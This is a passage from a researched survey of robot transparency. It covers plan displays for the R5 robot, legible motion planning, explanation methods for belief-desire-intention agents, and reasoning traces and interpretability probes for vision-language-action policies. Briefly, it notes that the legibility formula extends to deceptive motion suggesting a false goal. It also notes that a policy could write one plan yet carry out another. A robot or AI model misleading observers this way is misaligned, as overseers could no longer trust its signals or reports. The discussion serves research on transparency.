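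Suppose R5 is roaming when its heat sensor detects a person. Detect Human outranks Roam, so Instinct starts the routine of movements and lights. Then one of the tracks jams and the motor current rises. This releases Protect Motors, which has an even higher priority, so Instinct breaks off the routine, and R5 stops and signals for help. In the vocabulary of BDI agents, the drives are goals, and the drive that Instinct is carrying out is roughly the robot's current intention.

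Instinct reports all this as it happens through callbacks, small functions that the planner calls whenever something happens to an element of the plan. Five report that the element is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has hit an error or is still in progress, and the sixth reports what it has sensed. R5 sends these reports by Wi-Fi to a server, which logs them with timestamps in milliseconds.

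A program called ABOD3 then draws the plan as a branching diagram on a screen. Each element flashes when the planner calls it, glows more brightly the more often it is called, and dims once the calls stop. In the example, a bystander would see the glow move from Detect Human to Protect Motors as the robot halted. For the public, the researchers hid the lower branches, leaving little more than the six drives. People who watched the robot with this display described its aims more accurately than people who watched without it.

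The display draws on the program that selects the robot's actions, so nobody has to infer afterwards what the robot was doing. Someone who saw R5 stop suddenly beside them could learn at once that it had stopped to protect its motors and needed help.

### Debugging, speech and a phone app

ABOD3 began as a tool for programmers. With the earlier version, a programmer had to save a plan, load it into the planner, run the robot, read the log files and return to the editor to correct each mistake. ABOD3 shows the plan as it runs, so the programmer can trace an unexpected action back to the sensor reading that triggered it. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham add in *Robots That Make Sense* (2019) that it exposes a common fault in which two parts of a program keep triggering and interrupting each other. Both parts would keep glowing on the screen while the robot made no progress.

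Other researchers have tried to make robots transparent by having them hold a conversation. Wortham and colleagues preferred a display because language software takes a lot of computing power and a dialogue requires time and mental effort from the person. Computing power was a serious constraint on a hobbyist's processor like R5's, but it matters less now that a robot can send a question to a language model over a network. Time and effort still matter for someone who has a second or two to decide whether to step aside.

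A screen isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot speak its choice of behaviour aloud as it acted. This improved observers' understanding about as much as the display did. It also avoids most of the effort of dialogue, since nobody has to ask anything, but speech conveys far less information than a diagram. A reactive planner may call the elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, as Theodorou and colleagues point out, and a muttering robot has to leave out nearly all of those calls.

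Rotsidis and colleagues put the display on a phone. The user points the camera at R5 and draws a box around it, and the app tracks the robot and draws the plan beside it, with the drives numbered by priority. Tapping a drive opens its branches and hides the rest of the plan to save space. Several people can connect at once, and the robot needs no screen. But a stranger who meets the robot in a corridor must own a suitable phone, have the app installed and think of using it. The display therefore falls short of the aim that anyone should be able to see the robot's priorities.

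Live access also puts privacy at risk. Theodorou and colleagues warn that hackers, companies or governments could misuse data on a robot's sensors and internal state once that data can be retrieved. If a care robot's screen read "remind patient about missed dose", every visitor who saw it would learn about the patient's health.

### Movement that gives away the goal

A robot can also show its intention by the way it moves, without a screen or a voice. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

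The movement people expect from a robot can differ from the movement that reveals its goal soonest. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot is reaching for the right-hand one. People expect its hand to go straight there, but for much of a straight reach the hand could be going to either cup. Swinging out to the right first is less expected but shows the goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a formula. They assume that an observer expects the robot to be efficient, and they represent efficiency by a cost, such as the length of the path. Say the hand started at S and is now at Q, and write V(S) and V(Q) for the lowest cost of reaching a given cup from each of those points. With everything that is the same for both cups left out, the observer's probability for a cup is

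`P(cup | path so far) ∝ P(cup) × exp(V(S) − V(Q))`

P(cup) is how likely the observer thought that cup was before the hand moved. V(S) − V(Q) is the progress that the hand has made towards it, so the observer favours whichever cup the hand has got closer to. The legibility of the whole movement is the average probability of the true goal, with more weight on the early part:

`legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt`

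The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

Two cups stand 20 centimetres apart. The robot's hand starts 40 centimetres back from them, centred between the two. The observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to want either cup, and the penalty for a path is its length in units of 10 centimetres. The robot wants the right-hand cup. It can reach straight for it, or swing up to 5 centimetres to the right of the cup and come back, which makes the path about 5 centimetres longer.

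| Part of the reach completed | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight reach | Probability of the right-hand cup, curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 54% | 65% |
| Half | 61% | 76% |
| Three quarters | 73% | 83% |

At the start, each cup is 41.2 centimetres away. A quarter of the way along the curved reach, the right-hand cup is 30 centimetres away and the left-hand cup is 36.1. The hand has made 1.12 units of progress towards the right-hand cup and 0.52 towards the left-hand one, and e^1.12 ÷ (e^1.12 + e^0.52) is about 0.65. Weighting the four rows 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a legibility of about 0.56 for the straight reach and 0.63 for the curved one.

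To find a legible movement, the robot's software starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. These adjustments exaggerate the movement, though nobody programs the software to exaggerate.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Viewers stopped each video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and earlier correct answers scored more. They averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was real but small, which the researchers attributed mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer. When they asked five people how they expected HERB to reach, each described a different path. One thought that HERB's large hand would knock over the other object if it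 went straight.

Exaggerating a movement stops helping after a point. In one test, viewers of the most extreme path were more likely to think the robot was going for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a movement may depart from the expected one. In some scenes, there is little room to make a movement more legible. If the robot is reaching for the middle one of three cups, swinging to either side suggests the wrong cup. Near an obstacle, the most legible path can take the hand closer to it than people expect, so a designer may have to give up some clarity for safety.

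### Lights, projections and words

Designers have also tried lights and projections onto the floor. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) cites a user study in which people found projected arrows more socially acceptable than flashing lights. But lighting and objects in the way can spoil a projected image, according to *Mirror Skin* (2025), which describes a way to show on a robot's own surface where it intends to touch someone.

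Two experiments from 2026 compare such signals with speech. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, about 14 per cent of the answers were right, roughly what guessing among the six options would give. Body movements such as leaning and crouching raised this to 44 per cent, lights to 58, speech to 82 and written text to 88. The test favoured words, because the text and speech simply stated the action, as in "turning left", and the researchers had not optimised the body movements for legibility. Even so, a robot should probably use words when strangers who share its language must understand it immediately.

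People may understand a robot's signals better in online videos than in person. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested a wheeled robot with 100 people online and 139 in a Munich museum. The robot used either a strip of coloured lights or a small humanoid figure on top that spoke, turned its head and pointed. People found the figure easier to understand. Both methods did worse in the museum than online, with a larger drop for the lights. An experimenter triggered every message by remote control, so the study shows how well people read the signals, but not whether a robot's own software would send the right one.

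### What a passer-by still cannot see

Legible motion would let a firefighter at the door see early on that a rescue robot was heading for the exit, but not whether it was leaving because the building was empty or because its battery was low. Lights can also leave the reason unclear. In the museum experiment, the strip pulsed red both for an internal error and for a blocked path, so a visitor would not know whether to fetch a technician or move a box. The humanoid figure said that the way was blocked and asked people to clear it.

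Movement can reveal a robot's belief in some special cases. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help a person achieve a goal the person has chosen. The robot moves in a way that shows which goal it thinks the person has, and it signals its confidence by how much control it takes. This lets the person correct a wrong guess early, but the only belief it conveys is the one about the person's goal.

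A robot that can calculate which movement makes its goal obvious can also calculate which one suggests the wrong goal, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the legibility formula to this kind of deception. ABOD3's display is less likely to mislead by accident, because it takes its reports from the planner that chooses the robot's actions.

ABOD3 has a different limitation in that it suits small plans written by hand. R5's six drives fit easily on a monitor, but a program with hundreds of goals would need heavy summarising, and a neural network has no named drives to light up. Theodorou and colleagues argue that because people author artificial intelligence, it need never be mysterious in the way that products of evolution are. This is persuasive for R5, whose authors wrote every drive, but much less so for a robot whose designers chose only the training method and data.

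Even in a small plan, a display can correctly show which drive is active while the drive's label misleads viewers about what the robot has detected. R5's "Detect Human" drive responds to heat near an obstacle, but a viewer who sees it light up may assume that the robot has recognised a person. Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could trigger the drive and that the method is not very accurate.

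A display competes with the robot for attention. Someone reading the robot's plan on a phone is not watching the robot move beside them. The robot's appearance can also distract from the display. Wortham, in the thesis *Using Other Minds*, found that a bee-like cover on the robot drew people's eyes away from the transparency display. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) criticises earlier research on legible motion for assuming that observers are fully attentive, when people in stations and airports are often texting, talking or carrying things. Adding more signals may not help, since Cohen and colleagues found that a second signal did not make people's predictions more accurate when they already had text, speech or lights.

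Some people may not want to know the robot's intentions. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* describes a 2024 study of people meeting a robot in a narrow hallway. Novices strongly preferred an instruction, "Please continue moving forwards", to a statement of intent, "I will move out of the way", while experienced users preferred the statement of intent. A robot may therefore help strangers in a corridor most by telling them what to do.

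## Letting people ask the robot why

When a rescue robot drives out of a building, its display might show a firefighter that "return to base" is active, but not why the robot didn't stay with the survivor upstairs. Some researchers want robots to answer that question as a human colleague could, in the terms people use to explain their own actions.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argue that robots should explain their choices with the same concepts people use, because listeners already understand them. They take these concepts from Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studied how people explain what they do. When people give reasons for a choice, they cite what they wanted, what they believed, and what they liked or disliked about the options, which Malle calls "valuings". A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent already stores beliefs and goals, so its designers only have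 to add preferences.

The rescue robot's answers need to include its preferences. Without them, an answer could include a false belief about who was upstairs, but not the fact that the robot ranked returning to base above rescuing a survivor.

People also seem to like explanations that mention preferences. Winikoff and colleagues had 109 people rank five explanations of why someone had fetched coffee from a particular place. People favoured an explanation that combined a preference with beliefs, and one that compared the options concretely, over explanations that gave only beliefs or only a goal and beliefs. Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* again found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings, such as preferences, and that explanations with a single factor were too short. These surveys measured which explanations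 people liked, and those may not be the ones that help them understand a robot.

### The goal-plan tree

To produce such answers automatically, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents the agent's program as a goal-plan tree. Actions are at the bottom of the tree. Each has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can take the action, and a postcondition, which the action makes true. Goals, of which there are five types, are above the actions and branch into smaller goals or actions. A branch can have its own condition.

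| Type of goal | What the agent does with the branches | What an answer reports about branches not taken |
|---|---|---|
| `all` | Carries out every branch, in any order | Nothing, since it takes them all |
| `seq` | Carries out every branch in a fixed order | Nothing, since it takes them all |
| `one` | Chooses one available branch | Which were unavailable, and which available ones it preferred less |
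| `sone` | Goes through the branches in order and takes the first available one | Which earlier branches were unavailable |
| `xone` | Takes the only branch that can be available | Nothing, since the condition on the chosen branch rules out the rest |

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has poor free coffee, but its machine needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee in an office the agent can use only when she is there. A shop sells good coffee.

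```
getCoffee (one)
  if a staff card is available: getKitchenCoffee (seq)
      getStaffCard (one)
          if the agent has its own card: getOwnCard
          if a colleague is available: getOthersCard
      goto(kitchen)
      getCoffee(kitchen)
  if Ann is in the office: getOfficeCoffee (seq)
      goto(office), getPod, getCoffee(office)
  if the agent has money: getShopCoffee (seq)
      goto(shop), pay(shop), getCoffee(shop)
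```

### Collecting the reasons

Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The explanation program starts at that action and collects reasons from the tree above it.

The desires given in an explanation are the goals above the action, except any goal that offers a choice of branches. For example, "I wanted coffee" is left out because "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies it and is more informative.

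For beliefs, it starts with the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it. It leaves out any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about, such as being at the shop after going there. It adds the conditions on the branches that led to the action. At each `one` goal along the way, it also adds the failed conditions that made other branches unavailable.

To find the agent's preferences, the program checks the same `one` goals for branches that were available but not taken. It reports that the agent preferred the branch it took to those alternatives.

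The full answer has six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Desire: to get kitchen coffee | The goal above the action |
| Belief: I have my own card | The precondition of the action |
| Belief: a staff card is available | The condition on the kitchen branch |
| Belief: Ann is not in the office | The failed condition on the office branch |
| Preference: my own card over a colleague's | An available branch the agent did not take |
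| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | An available branch the agent did not take |

The earlier version in *Why Bad Coffee?* could explain a preference in more detail. Its designers gave each source of coffee a quality, a cost and a distance, so the agent could explain that it chose the kitchen's poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer. It could also mention preparations ("I needed to pay the shop in order to get coffee") and failures, for instance that it went to the shop because it had tried Ann's office first and she was gone.

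### "Why this instead of that?"

Someone who asks why the agent got its own card may have expected it to borrow a colleague's card and want to know why it didn't. They probably don't want an explanation about Ann. Researchers call this kind of question contrastive, and they call the expected action the foil.

Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. The program finds the lowest goal above both the actual action and the foil, here `getStaffCard`, which is where the agent chose between them. The decisions above this goal would have led to either action, so the program drops the desires, conditions and preferences that belong to them. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person is asking about the first thing that surprised them.

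To answer "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program keeps only two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that card to borrowing one. It drops the wish for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop.

How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the foil, the alternative the person asks about. Suppose the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. Those actions separate at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's rules return all six factors. One of them is Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

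People often leave the foil unstated. The program then works out an answer for every valid foil and merges them, which means that it drops a factor only if every one of those answers would drop it:

`why(X instead of ?) = ⋃ why(X instead of F), over every valid foil F`

A valid foil should be something the agent could have done instead of X. Checking this directly would mean exploring many possible runs, so Winikoff instead checks that the two actions are on different branches of a goal that offers a choice, and that each could be the first step on its branch. For getting its own card, the valid foils are borrowing a card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Merging the answers for these foils gives all six factors again, so in this example the person gets the short answer only by naming the foil. "Why did you go to the kitchen?" has no valid foil because that action is the second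 step in a fixed sequence, so the merged answer is empty and a designer would have to use the full one.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to test how much filtering shortens answers in larger programs. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, and every goal had between two and five branches. These settings came from a goal-plan tree that other researchers wrote for a pancake-making agent. For each action in each tree, Winikoff compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for every valid foil. Once full answers exceeded 10 factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, so filtering removed more factors as full answers grew. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, a lift controller and a logistics application.

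This is good evidence that a robot with a large program can still give a short answer. But every comparison used a specific foil, so the result doesn't apply to questions that leave the foil unstated. The test also measured only length, and a short answer can omit what the person wanted to know.

### A button for people who don't program

A list of factors such as `B:ownCard` is of little use to someone who has never seen the program. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted a debugging method for programmers so that a robot's users could ask it questions. They built it for GWENDOLEN, the BDI language that Dennis and Fisher's group uses to write the agents it verifies.

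The robot's software logs events as the robot runs, including what it perceives, which goals it adopts, which plans it selects and what it does. A user can ask why the robot performed an action, held a belief or had a goal, and the software traces the event back through the log. The robot acted because it had selected a plan containing that action. It selected the plan because it believed the plan's condition was met, and it believed this because of something it had perceived or had believed from the start.

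Koeman and colleagues made several changes for people who don't program. A dictionary, written separately for each application, turns code into plain language, so that `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". Each answer stops at the reason for selecting a plan or forming an intention, instead of going back to when the program started. Users can click on part of an answer to learn more. For example, a user who has asked why a robot lifted some rubble can click to find out why it believed it was at position (5, 5).

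A firefighter whose robot left because it believed the building was empty could click to find out why it believed that. The explanations go back only as far as perception, so the firefighter would learn just that the belief came from a sensor.

The researchers also tried the method on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to wind and risk tolerance. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to its intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs. The researchers had not yet formally evaluated the button, and they left "why not?" questions for later work. Mauri and Minor (2025), in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users*, observe that most newer explanation methods are mainly useful to developers and researchers rather than ordinary users.

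In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use a log to answer contrastive questions, such as why a household robot ordered beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. Their software finds the plan behind the order and the most similar plan that would have fetched a beer from the fridge. It lists the conditions that only the second plan required, then searches backwards through the log for the event that made each one false. In this example, the unmet condition is that the fridge contains beer, and the log shows that the robot dropped that belief when it reached the fridge.

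Davies and Esfandiari's comparison shows that Winikoff's method would also report that no beer was available. Their own method adds when the robot stopped believing there was some, which an investigator could check against camera footage. It works less well when both plans were possible, because then no missing condition explains the choice. It could show when the rescue robot stopped believing there was a survivor, but it could not explain why the robot ranked the battery above a survivor it knew about, unless the software had also logged its reason for choosing between plans.

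### Explaining without being asked

A bystander may not know that a robot can answer questions, or may have no time to ask. But a robot that explained every action would soon become annoying. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, looked for a rule for when a robot should explain itself unasked and what it should say.

In one survey, 33 people from academic institutions read about a kitchen robot doing unexpected things. In one scenario, someone asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it leaves the cups there and goes to the dishwasher first. The more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3.

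People also rated how useful different explanations were, from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered to the decision | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only its overall goal | 1.59 |
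| Only the unexpected action | 1.53 |

The low score for the goal makes sense in the dishwasher scenario, because the person gave the robot that goal. The score also supports Winikoff's decision to drop goals that the action and the foil share.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two procedures. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect to follow it. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it to the list, so that it doesn't explain the same sequence again. The list can start empty, in which case the robot explains everything once, or it can start with familiar pairs such as opening a door and going through it. A robot could keep a separate list for each user, since someone who didn't hear the request to clean the kitchen may wonder why the robot is going there.

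To decide what to say, the robot gathers the conditions behind its current intention and behind the larger intentions which that intention serves. It then finds the first upcoming step that will change one of those conditions, and reports the conditions and the steps up to that point. In the scenario, it would explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

The researchers demonstrated this in a simulated household but not on a physical robot. Their test for surprise is also crude, because it considers only the preceding action. A rescue robot normally drives to the exit after finishing a search, so "drive to exit" would count as expected. The robot would then have no reason to explain itself if it left a survivor behind, which is when people would most want an explanation. And once a robot has explained a sequence of actions, it treats that sequence as expected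 even if nobody was listening.

### Where the answers can go wrong

The accuracy of an answer from a goal-plan tree depends on the accuracy of the tree. Winikoff's method infers a preference whenever the agent could have taken another branch of a `one` goal, rather than reading the preference from the agent's memory. But by default, GWENDOLEN picks the first suitable plan listed in the program. If someone represents that choice as a `one` goal, the robot will report a preference even though it chose the plan only because it came earlier in the file.

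Drawing the choice as a `sone` goal, which takes the first available branch, describes the program correctly but can hide what an investigator needs. Suppose the rescue robot's program lists "return to base if the battery is low" before "stay if there is a survivor", and both conditions hold. Someone asks why the robot returned to base. Under Winikoff's rules, the explanation for a `sone` goal includes only earlier branches that were unavailable, and staying comes later, so the answer would be that the battery was low. This is true, but it omits that the robot knew about the survivor and that its program put the battery first. With a `one` goal, the answer would at least have included a preference for returning to base.

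The tree can also be a poor record of a particular run. The earlier model of explanation did not represent time, and it had trouble with programs that repeat the same plan or contain plans that call themselves. A robot that searches the same room twice might have different reasons each time. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues address this by taking the factors from a time-stamped record of what the agent believed and did during the run.

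Guessing the wrong foil can ruin an answer even when the tree is accurate. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. Its contrastive answer, "I did this because I have a spatula", explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air. But someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, and the filter had removed that fact.

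In another scenario, closer to that of the rescue robot, a drone agrees to guide a first responder, then heads for a charging station. The full explanation begins with its low battery. The contrastive explanation is that the drone moved instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. A responder left waiting would surely have had a different foil in mind, namely that the drone would guide them. Participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full explanation in both scenarios. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves, which is sensible, although it makes more work for the person asking.

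People may also have more pressing questions than "why?" Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Only 9.8 per cent were why-questions, and 28 per cent of those named an alternative, so explicit contrastive questions made up less than 3 per cent of the total. People asked most often about the details of what the robot had done. They rated as most important the questions about how it would handle difficult situations and how it made sure it was acting correctly, and ranked why-questions second from last.

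The survey weakens the case for building a household robot around why-questions, but it is less relevant to accidents. Its videos mostly showed robots completing ordinary chores, and only a few of the written reports described a failure such as a broken plate. Someone whose robot has just left a survivor behind has a much stronger reason to ask why. Still, the most important questions in the survey were about what might happen. Winikoff's method explains only past events, and Winikoff lists "what if?" questions as future work.

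All these methods also need a program with explicit goals, plans and conditions, usually written by hand. A language model can produce a fluent answer for a robot that has none of these, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the robot's logs, the model may make up its answer. Using a language model to write the plans brings back some of the same difficulty. *AgentSpeaX* points out that such plans lack a stable structure, which may make it harder to trace an action to its reasons.

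## Finding the reasons of robots controlled by neural networks

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the carrot in the red bowl", into movements of a robot's arm. The model consists of billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a belief or a goal, so an investigator who wants to know why the arm went left has no written goal or plan to consult.

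Researchers have tried to find out why robots controlled by neural networks act as they do. Some train the network to write out its reasoning before the robot moves, some examine the activity inside the network, and others infer the reasons from what the robot does.

### Movements without stated purposes

To make a vision-language-action model, engineers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. Each recording pairs the instruction and camera images with the operator's movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements. In OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, a movement command consists of seven numbers, which the network outputs much as it would seven words. Newer models such as π0.5, from the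 company Physical Intelligence, have a separate module called an action expert, which generates a stretch of smooth movement at once. Engineers call the trained controller a policy.

Lee, Mo and Han (2026) point out in *Act with Intent* that training by imitation leaves the purpose of each movement implicit, because the recordings contain what the operator did but not why. Suppose operators always push a cup aside before picking up the plate behind it. The network might learn to clear obstacles, to push cups, or just to sweep its hand across that part of the table. All three fit the recordings, and nobody could tell which one the network had learned until someone moved the cup.

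### Writing the reasoning down first

One approach is to train the network to produce reasons in words. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write a reasoning trace before each movement. The trace always has the same parts in the same order, starting with the task and ending with details of the scene.

| Part of the trace | Example for a robot that has just picked up a carrot |
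|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go |
| Current step | The robot has the carrot, so go to the bowl |
| Movement | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
| Gripper | Where the robot's hand is in the camera image |
| Objects | The name and outline box of each object in the image |

The recordings contained no such text, and people could not have written it for millions of moments, so the researchers generated it automatically. One model described each scene and another located the objects. Software worked out from the robot's recorded positions which way the arm was about to move, such as left or up. Google's language model Gemini then used the instruction, the description and the movements to write a plan, the current step and a brief explanation. This process covered more than 2.5 million recorded moments in seven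 days.

The explanations are therefore Gemini's guesses about why human operators moved as they did, and the policy learns to write similar text. A network that has learned to write "move to the carrot" before moving to the carrot may well come to rely on those words, but the training does not guarantee this.

The traces raised the robot's success rate. On a physical arm, across tasks that included unfamiliar objects and instructions, it rose from 44 to 66 per cent with the usual camera view and from 30 to 64 per cent with a new one. The traces also helped to explain failures. When someone asked for a screwdriver and the robot reached for a hammer, its trace showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, so an engineer could see at once that the fault was in recognition.

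People could correct the robot through the same text. In one test, a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT used the remark to rewrite the trace, and the policy continued from the new version. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent. Zawalski and colleagues caution that a policy could still write one plan and carry out another, which needs separate testing.

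Writing a trace also takes time, because it uses about 350 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), compared with seven for the movement alone. Keeping the higher-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time sped the robot up by 24 per cent.

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, found a further problem with producing text and movements in the same way, one token after another. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, adding a trace to an existing policy lowered its success from 85.5 to 81.3 per cent and made each decision take four times as long. Words depend on the words before them, but the numbers in a movement command can be worked out together. Their policy, DeepThinkVLA, therefore changes method partway through. For the instruction "turn on the stove", it works like this:

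1. The network receives the camera image and the instruction.
2. It writes a short trace, token by token. In an example from Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the trace locates the stove and its knob, places the arm nearby, and ends with the step "Turn the knob on the stove."
3. It computes the next ten movements in a single pass. Each has seven numbers, and all 70 can draw on the image, the instruction and the finished trace.
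4. After those ten movements, it takes in a new image and writes a new trace.

The policy learns this in two stages. First it imitates 273,465 annotated frames from LIBERO. A large vision-language model annotated the key moments, when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model annotated the frames between. Then the policy trains in simulation, where it receives a reward for completing the task and a small one for keeping the trace in the right format.

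The reward does not depend on what the trace means, so practice reinforces whatever text comes before success, whether or not a reader could learn the real reason for the robot's action from it. A penalty for differing too much from the first-stage policy limits how odd the text can become.

The annotations also restrict what an investigator could learn. Yin and colleagues told the large model to describe the objects, the obstacles and the next step in at most 50 words, and not to mention earlier success or failure. A policy trained on such text seems unlikely to write that its last grasp failed, which an investigator would want to know.

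DeepThinkVLA completed 97.0 per cent of the LIBERO tasks. A version on a physical two-armed robot succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts at three tasks, with 20 attempts at each. That version had only the first stage of training, because learning by trial and error on real hardware would have been unsafe.

If traces like these are faithful, they come close to what the firefighter at the door of the collapsed building needs. The policy produces the text before the robot moves, so a person or a monitoring program could stop the robot. But a policy would probably write "person upstairs, battery low" only if its training text had compared goals. In both projects, the traces mostly describe where things are and what to do next, which are something like beliefs and intentions. They reveal little about which goal the robot ranks first.

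### Reasoning in images and hidden states

Trinh and colleagues describe policies that reason through an intermediate step, which can be text, a predicted image of the future, or a hidden state (a list of numbers inside the network). They write that a person can read or rewrite only the text.

A predicted image can show a person where an object is expected to end up, but not why the robot is moving it there. Some policies combine images with written reasoning. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) presents one that can retrieve more visual evidence partway through its reasoning, so an investigator could at least check which evidence it retrieved.

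Reasoning in hidden states is a bigger loss for inspection, but there is a serious argument for it. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that words are too coarse for controlling an arm. A step such as "pick up the cup" covers many movements, so it gives little guidance about the next one, and language is poor at conveying exact positions and forces. Their policy reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into text. Its average success on parts of tasks was 40.4 per cent higher than that of π0.5 on one physical robot and 26.3 per cent higher on another.

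Wu and colleagues call this reasoning verifiable because, during training, a second copy of the network must be able to predict the right movements from the same numbers. This shows that the numbers carry useful information, but only another network can use them, so the test doesn't help a person check the robot's reasons.

Lee and colleagues also use hidden states, but theirs might be easier to inspect. During training, a vision-language model processes each stretch of recorded behaviour and infers its purpose. The policy learns to reproduce that interpretation, as numbers, at a fixed point inside its action module, and then uses it to complete the movement. The method raised the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 from 64.3 to 84.7 per cent on one simulated benchmark, and it raised success in real tabletop tasks from 62.0 to 68.7 per cent. An investigator would know where to look for the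 intention, but reading it would still take work, because the vision-language model is used only during training.

Models from leading robot makers can also act without written reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, the module that generates movements receives the scene and the instruction only as embeddings, lists of numbers computed by the vision-language part. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), other teams still widely used π0.5 as a starting point more than a year after its release, and both top entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in simulated housework, had used it.

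In that report, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had control for 14 of the 100 tasks in the 2026 challenge. Language models can control a robot by choosing among learned skills, writing control code or directing a lower-level policy. When the model writes code or chooses skills, it leaves a plan that an investigator can read. But if a learned policy then carries out the movements, the reasons for those movements remain as hidden as they would be without the language model.

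### Examining the network's activations

To study robot policies that produce no text, researchers have borrowed tools from research on language models. Each layer of a neural network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers use these tools to find out what the numbers represent and whether the robot's movements depend on them.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact, such as which object the instruction named, from the network's activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain that information, although the network may not be using it.

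A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations of the robot's control network as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. Researchers look at when each feature is active, and might label one "approaching" if it becomes active whenever the robot's hand nears an object.

Activation patching tests whether the information affects the robot's behaviour. Researchers record the network's activations in one run and copy some of them into another. If the robot's behaviour changes to match the first run, it depends on something in the copied activations. This is the closest equivalent to editing the entry for "person upstairs" in a BDI agent's memory, except that the activations have no labels saying what they represent.

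These tools could in principle settle the rescue case without relying on the robot's own reports. An investigator could train a probe on scenes with and without a person, then run the robot's stored camera images back through the network to see whether it had detected the survivor. Patching in activations from an empty building would show whether detecting the survivor had affected the robot's decision to leave. None of these studies has attempted anything this ambitious, but they have taken some of the steps.

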